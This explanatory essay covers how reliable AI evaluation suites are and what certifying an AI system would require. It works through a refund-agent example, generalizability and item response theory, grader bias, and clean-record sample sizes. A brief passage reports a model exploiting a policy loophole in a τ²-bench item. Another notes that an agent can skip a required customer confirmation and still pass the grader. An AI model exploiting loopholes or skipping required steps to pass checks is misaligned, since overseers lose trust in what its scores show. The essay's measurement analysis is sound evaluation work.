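# How reliable AI evaluation suites are across capabilities, and what certifying an AI system should require

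## What an evaluation suite measures and what a certificate claims

An AI evaluation suite is a set of tests given to an AI system and summarised in scores. Developers use suites to compare versions of a product, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to look for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (November 2024) that it speaks of suites because "there is no one test which is the test". Its suites combine automated question sets, sessions in which experts probe a model, and studies of whether people manage harmful tasks better with a model's help.

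A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined system meets defined requirements for a defined use. Aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing have long depended on them. Lawmakers, buyers and some developers now want AI test results to support certificates for AI systems, so it is important to know what a test score consists of.

### One refund, from item to average

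Suppose a shop puts a customer-service agent in charge of returns. The agent is a language model connected to software tools that look up and change orders. A suite for it might cover refunds, cancellations and handing difficult cases to staff, an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by the AI developer Anthropic. A suite usually contains several benchmarks, which are published tests that each have their own tasks, setup and scoring rule. One that fits the shop well is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which uses an invented airline and an invented retailer with 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

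An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. In one of the 115 retail items, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. A second language model plays Davis from a script that the agent never sees. The agent should return the bottle, which cost $54.04, and tell her that she saves that amount and would have saved $41.64 with the exchange.

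A run is one attempt at an item (Anthropic calls items "tasks" and runs "trials"). Runs of the same item vary because the output of both language models is partly random. The test setup, which consists of the database, tools, prompts and computing limits, stays fixed.

When the conversation ends, a grader decides whether the run passed. A grader can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Yao and colleagues use a fixed rule with two checks:

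r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct database, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, in this case the two amounts, and 0 otherwise. The rule multiplies the two terms, so an agent that returns the bottle but leaves out the $41.64 scores 0. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test uses more graders. A model grades the conversation for empathy and clear explanation, while code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and finished within ten turns.

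If the agent passes six of eight runs on the water-bottle item, its score on that item is 0.75. Its retail score is the mean over all 115 items, and a suite's headline number is a further average over benchmarks. These averages depend on how the results are weighted. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, passed about 61% of runs in the retail half of τ-bench and about 35% in the airline half, which has 50 items. Its overall score is 48% if the two halves count equally and 53% if every item does. Neither figure shows how the agent did on a particular item, such as Mei Davis's refund. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, criticises τ-bench's method of combining scores for overrating some models, and reports that some of its tasks remain unsolvable even after revisions.

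### A steady test and a steady agent

"Reliable" causes confusion here because engineers apply it to products and psychologists apply it to tests. Test reliability is how consistent a test's results are across different runs, items, prompts or graders. System reliability is how consistently the AI system performs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the product sense when it defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given length of time. Researchers at Princeton University quoted this definition in their comments on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark testing.

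An average score is a poor guide to system reliability. Suppose two agents each pass 75% of runs on four refund items. One always passes the first three items and always fails the fourth, while the other passes each item three times in four, unpredictably. A shop could use the first agent and send the fourth kind of request to a person, but it can't predict which requests the second will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistency measure that distinguishes the two. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over the items, where p is the share of an item's runs that pass. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.25. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

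Yao and colleagues take a different route and estimate the chance that several runs of the same item all succeed. With c passes in n runs, their estimate for k runs is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Six passes in eight runs gives 20/56, or about 36%, for three successes out of three. Anthropic's simpler sum, 0.75³ ≈ 42%, is correct when 75% is the agent's true rate, but it tends to be too generous when 75% is itself an estimate from a few runs. For GPT-4o in the retail shop, the chance of eight successes out of eight was about 25%. Had the model passed every item with the same 61% probability, that figure would have been about 2%. So its failures must have clustered on particular items, which the 61% alone does not reveal.

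The agent's erratic behavior doesn't make τ-bench unreliable, because the test can still measure the agent's pass rate precisely. If a tester put the agent through 1,000 independent runs and found a pass rate near 75%, repeating the exercise the next day would usually give a result within about three percentage points of 75%.

A score can also change when the agent's behavior does not. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), warns that language models used as graders can be inconsistent from one run to the next. An agent that handles every return in the same way could therefore receive different scores for tone.

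Some variation in scores is hard to attribute to either the test or the system. Anthropic reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the answers (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A tester who wants a stable ranking will see this as a flaw in the test, but Rabanser and colleagues would see it as a flaw in the system, because they count consistency under rewording as part of an agent's reliability. A shop whose customers phrase their requests differently would agree with them. The right reading depends on what the score is for, and measurement theory has methods for estimating how much each source of variation contributes.

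### Consistent and wrong

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. For example, a high retail score on τ-bench may be good evidence that an agent can operate a returns database but weak evidence that it follows the shop's rules.

The water-bottle item shows how a test can give consistent results that don't support the conclusion drawn from them. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return goes through. The grader checks the final database and the amounts in the messages, but not whether the agent asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue the return without confirmation and still pass. An agent that never asks would pass this item every time, on any day and in any laboratory that ran the same code, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent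 follows the policy.

Anthropic made this sort of mistake when it tested its models for social stereotypes with a benchmark called BBQ, whose bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some models scored 0, and the team was pleased until one of the benchmark's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. More runs would have produced the same score. Checking a different quantity, the share of questions answered, exposed the problem.

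Graders can also score a system too low. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one. The grader marked this solution as a failure.

The usual protection is to decide what to measure before choosing the test. This target, such as coding skill or honesty, is called the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises testers to define the construct precisely in advance, explain why the chosen tasks represent it, and check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It treats whether test results carry over to real conditions as a related matter. For a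 shop, that is most of what matters. Predictive validity is a narrower term for how well a test score predicts results in actual use.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate for the refund agent would need to be much more specific than a score. It might state that version 4.2 of the agent, with a named model and a listed set of tools, handles returns of up to $100 in English-language retail chat, and issues refunds without confirmation in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. (The example is invented, as is the threshold.)

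The version matters because customers use a whole system. Singapore AISI distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes filters, the company documents it can search and the tools it can use. A model that invents a historical fact in general conversation may invent a refund policy when a shop deploys it, and if it has access to payments, it may refund the wrong order. A good benchmark result for the model is therefore at most a starting point for certifying the whole system.

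Certifiers also have to decide what to require. Singapore AISI notes that universal pass marks rarely exist for AI systems and suggests two substitutes. Testers can name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score and retest until they disappear, or they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or human staff. Older industries have more precise requirements. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which specifies both the kind of failure and a tolerable rate, whereas an average pass rate specifies neither.

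The body that issues a certificate must also have the standing to do so. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses the organisations that issue certificates. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, accreditation would confirm that AI assurance firms are competent, impartial and consistent. One UKAS project concerns certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate is evidence of how a company manages AI, but a customer still needs other evidence of how often the company's agent refunds the wrong order.

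Independent checking of individual AI systems is a new industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but specialist third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. The law firm Burges Salmon lists three ways the department considered to raise quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. All three apply to those who do the checking, and the department made the last two longer-term goals. The roadmap, as quoted by another law firm, Wiggin (2025), held back on accrediting firms because the market was still too new for general requirements.

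Last, a certificate needs to expire. A fixed date is simple, but software often changes before the date arrives. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute listed changes that should prompt new tests, including significant model updates, new tools such as web search, and fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose. It also included outside events, such as the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. The institute was discussing when to test, but the same events are sensible grounds for a certificate to lapse. For example, if the shop replaces the model inside its agent, the old certificate no longer describes the product the shop runs.

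Benchmark results, audit reports and developers' safety arguments can look like certificates. A benchmark result records how a system did on certain items under a certain setup, without setting a requirement or vouching for the system's suitability for a use. An audit is an independent examination, which Anthropic describes as deeper than an ordinary third-party evaluation and more focused on risks. Auditors may report serious problems, or none, without declaring that the system meets a standard. In a safety argument, often called a safety case when it has a formal structure, a developer explains, with evidence, why it believes its own system is safe enough. Outsiders can check parts of the argument, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment partly as a way to confirm such claims, but the argument still comes from the party that wants to release the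 product. Any of these documents can be used as evidence for a certificate, and the evidence the law requires varies with the jurisdiction and the use.

### The UK institute's position in 2024

The best-resourced public testers declined early on to certify anything. The AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute a year later, stated in February that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It described testing as a nascent science with virtually no established standards of best practice, and added that it was not a regulator or responsible for developers' release decisions. Its sense in *Early lessons*, on 24 October, was that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". In its anniversary note a few weeks later, it said that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

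The institute argued in *Early lessons* that independent testing is still useful because it warns governments of new risks, helps developers fix their safeguards and provides an outside check on companies' claims. Tests can serve these purposes even when their evidence is too weak to support a certificate. For example, a test that catches half of the serious faults is well worth running, but a clean result from it is a poor reason to certify that a system has none.

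This was a judgement about the methods of 2024, which have since improved somewhat. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guidance, on automated evaluation. The guidance deals mainly with capability tests of models. It leaves the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents, such as the shop's refund agent, to other work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next round of work.

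Britain's AI Security Institute would need more than better science to become a certifier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. In October, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers, but hoped shared best practice could later inform formal standards.

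The institute's 2024 statement also used "certification" broadly, to mean "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'". It was about the most capable general-purpose models and risks such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Certifying that one version of one agent asks before it refunds a water bottle is a far smaller task. Whether test results can support even that depends on how much scores vary across repeated runs, how many test items and graders are faulty, and how well results carry over to real customers.

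## Measurement theory: the sources of variation in a score

An agent that passes 65% of its runs on a refund test might have passed 60% or 70% with different refund tasks, on another day or with a different grader. Most of the tools for dealing with this variation come from educational testing, where students' scores have the same problem. The oldest, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, call that single term a principal limitation because it combines every source of error. A tester who knows only the total error can't tell whether to write more tasks, repeat the runs or add graders.

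Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits measurement error by source. The tester first decides what the scores should tell apart, such as students in an exam or, usually, systems in an AI benchmark. The tester then lists the conditions that could acceptably have been different, such as the items, graders and runs. A system's true score, known in the theory as its universe score, is the average it would get over all those acceptable conditions. Error is the difference between an actual score and that average.

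The correct list of conditions depends on how the system will be used. The refund shop should include wording, but a company whose software always sends the same prompt can leave it out. The true score changes with the list, so a tester should choose the list before calculating anything.

### What makes one result differ from another

Suppose several agents each attempt the same refund tasks several times, and a fixed rule marks every run 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A single result is then a sum:

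result = overall average + system effect + item effect + system-item effect + run effect

The system effect is how much better or worse an agent is than the average agent. The item effect is how much easier or harder a task is for agents in general. The system-item effect is how much better or worse an agent does on one task than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that has memorised a question. The run effect is the difference, due to luck, between one attempt and the agent's average on that task. These effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the results.

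Grading by people or language models adds sources of variation. A grader may be strict with every system (a grader effect) or may favor one system's style (a system-grader effect).

To estimate the variances, a tester runs a generalizability study, ideally with every system attempting every item more than once. The run variance is the variance among repeated runs of one system on one item, averaged over all such pairs. The tester finds the other variances by subtraction. For example, the systems' average scores vary more than their true scores because each average includes some error, so the tester estimates the variance that error alone would produce and subtracts it from the variance of the averages.

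Each agent needs to try each item more than once. With a single attempt, the tester can't distinguish an agent's particular weakness on that item from an unlucky attempt, and Stanford AIMS Lab describes the two variances as perfectly confounded. Each repeat must also generate a new answer. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), Anand's study of benchmarks that use language models as graders, the software between the researcher and the models at first answered 99.8% of repeat requests with a stored copy of the earlier answer. The run variance came out as zero, and the graders looked perfectly consistent until response identifiers in the logs revealed the fault.

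### Ranking systems and passing them

Averaging reduces error. Write V_s for the variance between systems, V_i for items, V_si for system-item pairs and V_r for runs. With n_i items and n_r runs of each, the error variance in a ranking is

V_rel = V_si / n_i + V_r / (n_i × n_r)

The item variance does not appear. All the agents take the same test, so if it happens to contain many hard tasks, their scores fall together and their order stays the same. The generalizability coefficient is

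G = V_s / (V_s + V_rel)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in systems' scores that comes from real differences between them, counting only variance that affects their ranking. It runs from 0 to 1, and testers commonly look for at least 0.80.

A pass mark is different because it stays put when the items get harder. If the mark is 0.60, an agent that would pass a typical test may fail one with an unusually hard set of tasks. The error variance for a pass mark therefore includes the items:

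V_abs = V_i / n_i + V_si / n_i + V_r / (n_i × n_r)

Putting this larger error into the same ratio gives the dependability coefficient:

Φ = V_s / (V_s + V_abs)

Φ can be lower than G but not higher, so a suite can be precise enough to rank agents but too imprecise to decide whether one of them passes. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module, calculates a G of 0.74 and a Φ of 0.68 for a writing exam with three essay prompts and two raters.

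### A hypothetical refund benchmark

The numbers below are invented. The four variances add up to 0.24, which is the variance of pass-or-fail results that average 0.60.

| Source | Variance for one run | With 100 items, one run each | Where it counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.010 | 0.0100 | Nowhere: this is the signal |
| Items | 0.08 | 0.0008 | Pass marks |
| System-item pairs | 0.05 | 0.0005 | Rankings and pass marks |
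| Runs | 0.10 | 0.0010 | Rankings and pass marks |

For a ranking, the error variance is 0.0005 + 0.0010 = 0.0015, so G is 0.010 / 0.0115, or 0.87. With five runs of each item, the run part falls from 0.0010 to 0.0002 and G rises to 0.93.

A tester with only one run per item could have calculated the 0.87 but not the 0.93. The tester would know that the system-item and run variances total 0.15, but not how much each contributes. Five runs would have raised G to 0.97 if the whole total were run variance, and left it at 0.87 if none of it were.

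Now suppose the shop compares only the leading models, which are nearly equal. The variance between systems is 0.0005, so their true scores typically differ from the average by about two percentage points rather than ten. The error variance is still 0.0015, and G drops to 0.25. Three quarters of the variance in the leading models' scores is now noise, although the test is the same. Even five runs would raise G only to 0.42.

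*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models on four safety benchmarks under four test setups, and estimated a system variance of about 0.0007 and a G of 0.25. The 95% interval for G ran from 0 to 0.88, so the suite might be nearly useless for ranking these models or quite good at it. Intervals this wide are normal when a study includes few systems. Anyone claiming that a benchmark "has a reliability of 0.87" therefore needs to name the systems behind the figure, and preferably give an interval.

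Anand recommends reporting the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect:

1.96 × √(2 × V_rel)

In the refund example, the detectable difference is about 0.107, so two agents need to score almost 11 points apart before the tester can be confident that one is better. The formula leaves out the system variance, V_s, which makes the result much more stable. In Anand's data, the margin of uncertainty was about 7% for the detectable difference and over 100% for the system variance.

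Certifying one agent requires a different calculation. Suppose the agent scores 0.65 against a pass mark of 0.60. The absolute error variance is 0.0008 + 0.0005 + 0.0010 = 0.0023, and its square root, the absolute standard error, is about 0.048, so the agent is roughly one standard error above the mark. An agent whose true score was exactly 0.60 would score at least 0.65 on about 15% of such tests. A 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.56 to 0.74, which includes the pass mark, so the result does not establish a pass.

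Φ is high in this example, at 0.81, but it depends on how much the other agents differ, and the certificate is about one agent. Among the near-equal models, Φ would be 0.18, with exactly the same standard error and the same doubt about the pass. I think a certifier should therefore ask for the standard error rather than Φ.

Repeating the runs would not make the result conclusive. Even with unlimited runs of the same 100 items, the standard error would be 0.036, because a different sample of items might have been easier or harder. To distinguish a score of 0.65 from the mark at the usual 95% level, the tester would need about 354 items with one run each.

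The answer changes if the certificate covers only those 100 tasks. The tasks are then fixed, so luck is the only source of error left, and running each task five times reduces the standard error to 0.014. A score of 0.65 would clearly pass. Brennan calls this fixing a facet. In the writing exam, it raises G from 0.74 to 0.88, but the result no longer supports conclusions about other essay prompts. Customers bring requests that are not in the test, so the shop needs a certificate that covers those requests too, with the larger standard error. Even that error is right only if the 100 tasks resemble a random sample of what customers ask for.

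### When every item is easy

So far the example has used one error figure for every agent. Lee and Harris point out that error usually varies with the level of the score, and item response theory is the standard way to model this. It places systems and items on a common scale. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a system of ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system passes half the time, and a is its discrimination, how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. On all eight, they rejected the simpler assumption that every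 item has the same discrimination, and they found that the guessing parameter rarely improved the fit.

The information in an item is how much one result narrows down the system's ability. It equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which gives

I = a²P(1 − P)

A test's total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of that total (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

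Suppose a test has 100 items with a = 1, and the systems' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. For a system that passes each item half the time, each item contributes 0.25 to the information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. For a system that passes each item 99% of the time, each item contributes 0.0099, so the total is 0.99 and the standard error is about 1, which is as large as the typical difference between systems. As ability rises further, the chance of failure and the information both shrink exponentially.

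The 99% system fails about one item on the test, and a system one standard deviation better would fail 0.37 items on average, so a single test can't distinguish them. Measuring the 99% system as precisely as the test measures a 50% system would take about 2,500 items of this kind.

Stanford AIMS Lab expresses the same collapse as conditional reliability, the reliability at one level of ability:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / (I_total × V_θ)

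V_θ is the variance of the systems' abilities. In the example, conditional reliability falls from 0.96 for the middling system to about zero for the strong one. A benchmark can therefore have a high overall coefficient because it measures weak and middling systems reliably, yet provide almost no information about which leading model is best.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, measured the problem on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks, using 12 models, several of them small ones from 2023. With the estimated item difficulties treated as exact, 88% of the items carried almost no information at the ability of the strongest model. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties cut this to 6.5%, but the models were still hard to rank, and only 2 of the 66 pairs were clearly separated. Near-perfect scores can also lower reliability in a way that can be mistaken for disagreement between graders.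 *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 on a measure of safety and attributes it to the models all scoring near the ceiling, with the graders largely in agreement.

Using harder items is the obvious way to improve a ranking. Using more discriminating items does little by itself. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that high discrimination adds much information only when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

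An easy test is less of a problem when scores are compared with a pass mark. With 100 items, the standard error due to chance is five percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and one point at 99%. Near the ceiling, the pass rate becomes more precise but the ability estimate becomes less precise, because a large change in ability barely changes the score. A test of whether agents ask before issuing a refund should be easy for a good agent, and a certifier has no reason to make it harder just to spread out the scores. Sample size separately determines how rare a failure the test can rule out.

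### Choosing the numbers of items, runs and graders

Once a tester has variance estimates, a planning study (a "decision study" in the theory) is mostly arithmetic. The tester puts different numbers of items, runs and graders into the formulas to find the cheapest design that is precise enough.

Suppose the shop wants a G of 0.80 among the near-equal leading models. The error variance then has to fall to 0.000125, which takes 1,200 items with one run each, or 560 items with five runs each, for a total of 2,800 runs. If items are free, new items are always a better use of computing than repeat runs, because repeats average out only luck and new items also average out peculiar weaknesses.

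Items are rarely free, since somebody has to write each refund task and check its answer. If an item costs c times as much as a run, the cheapest number of runs per item for a ranking is

n_r = √(c × V_r / V_si)

With c = 50, this gives ten runs per item, and the shop needs 480 items. This costs less than half as much as 1,200 items with one run each.

Graders add a term that behaves differently. If V_sg is the system-grader variance and n_g the number of graders, the ranking error gains V_sg / n_g, along with smaller terms that shrink as items accumulate. The number of items does not appear in V_sg / n_g. With one grader, then, G can never exceed

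V_s / (V_s + V_sg)

however long the test is. The algebra is old, but Anand measured the ceiling on several public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, a single current model scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. Five such graders could do it with 30 items. On the three other item sets the ceiling for one current grader was above 0.80, so a single grader is sometimes enough.

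These requirements depend heavily on which graders a tester would accept. When Anand's panel also included an older model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, the number of graders needed for MT-Bench rose from 5 to 25. The requirements also depend on the scoring instructions. In a matched comparison, replacing the generic 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a 1-to-10 scale and some reference answers, cut the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. It makes sense to improve the rubric before paying for a larger panel.

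*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that repeated runs can be a misleading check on graders. The tutorial uses simulated data in which language models mark 120 short emails by learners of English. When one model graded the emails again with the same prompt, its marks were very similar, with a consistency of about 0.93. But G was only 0.74 once other models and wordings of the instructions counted as acceptable. Five runs of the same grader raised G to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88 and cost less.

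Testers can also save money with adaptive testing, in which a computer picks each new item to be as informative as possible about the system being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could recover the full score on several safety benchmarks, at 97–99% lower cost. The method depends on good estimates of each item's properties, which are hard to get from a few hundred models. When they split their models in half, the 25 items on one benchmark that appeared most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. Statistical corrections raised this to 68%.

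Selecting items needs particular care when there is a pass mark. Items that separate agents well are not a random sample of customers' requests, so an agent's raw pass rate on them does not estimate its pass rate in the shop. The tester has to convert the result back to the full set of items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with a regression, and the certificate then also depends on that conversion.

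### Errors that every run shares

An error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the variances, because they measure only differences between scores. Suppose the refund test's grader, like τ-bench's, doesn't detect missing confirmations, and this adds five points to every agent's score. The overall average rises, but G, Φ and the standard error stay the same. Adding items shrinks the standard error without removing the five points, so a longer test can make the tester more confident in a wrong answer. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.015. An agent with a real pass rate of 0.59 scores about 0.64 and appears to clear the 0.60 mark by more than two and a half standard errors.

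Some biases even raise the coefficients. If a grader rewards long answers, agents that write at length gain on every item and in every run, and the calculation counts that gain as a real difference between systems. If this added 0.002 to the system variance in the refund example, G would rise from 0.87 to 0.89. According to Lee and Harris, the variance of such a bias belongs with the true-score variance, if it enters the coefficient at all.

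Kishore built this fault into the simulated emails. The panel of four wordings and three models reached a G of 0.93 and agreed with human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. But the models were giving too much credit for length, which could not be detected from either figure. The fault showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human marks with the length of each email, a check that requires someone to suspect length already.

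Having graders choose between two answers, instead of scoring each one, has a similar weakness. When Anand had language models do this, they agreed so well about the systems that the ceiling for a single grader rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Anand could measure this because the graders saw every pair in both orders. If the tested system's answer had always come first, adding more items and graders would not have removed the advantage.

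## Statistical limits on what a finite set of tests can certify

If a refund agent passes every test, its estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error from the usual formula, but the agent could still fail sometimes. A tester can calculate the highest failure rate that would still give the agent a reasonable chance of passing every test.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests to make that probability no more than 5%:

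(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the agent needs 299 clean tests. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, 3/p is a quick estimate of the number of tests. Certifying that the refund agent from the earlier example makes fewer than one unconfirmed refund in a thousand conversations would therefore take almost 3,000 conversations with no unconfirmed refunds.

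The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This differs from the probability that this particular agent is below the limit, which also depends on how likely it was to be below the limit before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people base decisions on both kinds of confidence, although the two mean very different things.

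If the tester is willing to accept one failure, the probability of exactly one has to go into the sum:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 1% limit | Tests needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Allowing one failure lengthens the test by nearly 60%, from 299 runs to 473. The tester must fix the number of allowed failures before starting. A tester who plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 if one fails will pass an agent with a true failure rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time. A tester who starts a new batch of 299 after every failed batch will probably pass that agent within 14 batches.

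Good agents often fail these tests too. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of a 0.1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 conversations. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, the chance is 78%. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a longer test that allows for them.

### When the tests are not independent, realistic or current

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn at random from real use, and that the system does not change. Benchmarks rarely meet all of these conditions.

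A tester could reach 2,990 conversations by running each of τ-bench's 115 retail items 26 times. If the agent's failures are random and equally likely on every item, seeing none supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate. But if the agent always fails on some kinds of item and never on others, the repeats add no information, and passing all 115 items supports a limit of only 2.6%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the variance comes from items and how much from runs. This range assumes that the 115 items are a random sample of customers' requests, which is doubtful because the benchmark's shop is invented.

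Unrealistic tests can distort a reliability estimate more than dependent ones. Suppose gift returns are 5% of real requests and the agent mishandles one in ten of them, so that it fails in 0.5% of real conversations. If the test has no gift returns, the agent can pass any number of test conversations while failing customers at five times the permitted rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described the same problem for conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another.

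Strictly, the count has to start again if the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, in discussing bug fixes, that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. A shop that replaces its model after 2,000 clean conversations can't complete the test with 995 more. To carry over part of the old record, it needs an argument that the new version is no worse.

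### Failure rates too low to test

The refund shop can probably run 3,000 simulated conversations. Aircraft and cars must meet much lower limits on failure rates, and several well-known calculations show that testing alone cannot establish that they do.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

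Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and assumed the trend would continue. By their calculation, it would take 23 repairs to reach the required level, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. The refund agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, since a tester can run many conversations at once.

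Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior belief, they calculated that after a failure-free time t₀, the chance of a further failure-free time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To give the same odds for a billion hours, an observer would need to have already seen a billion without a failure. Such a strict reliability target can be reasonable, because even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

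*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the clean-record formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars have some fatal crashes but are 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

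These numbers depend on how rare the failure is. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the clean-record test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles, or two months with the same fleet. Crash records from cars in service can therefore settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

### Evidence from outside the test

Nobody in this debate disputes the arithmetic. The replies bring in other evidence, so that testing doesn't have to prove everything.

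Zhao and colleagues start from what an assessor already believes about the system. They ask for a modest statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a target of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the most pessimistic one, in which the car either barely meets the target or barely misses the required limit. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

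θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the target and p is the limit. With θ at 0.9, the developer needs 69 million miles without a death to show human-level safety, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ at 0.1, the developer needs 476 million.

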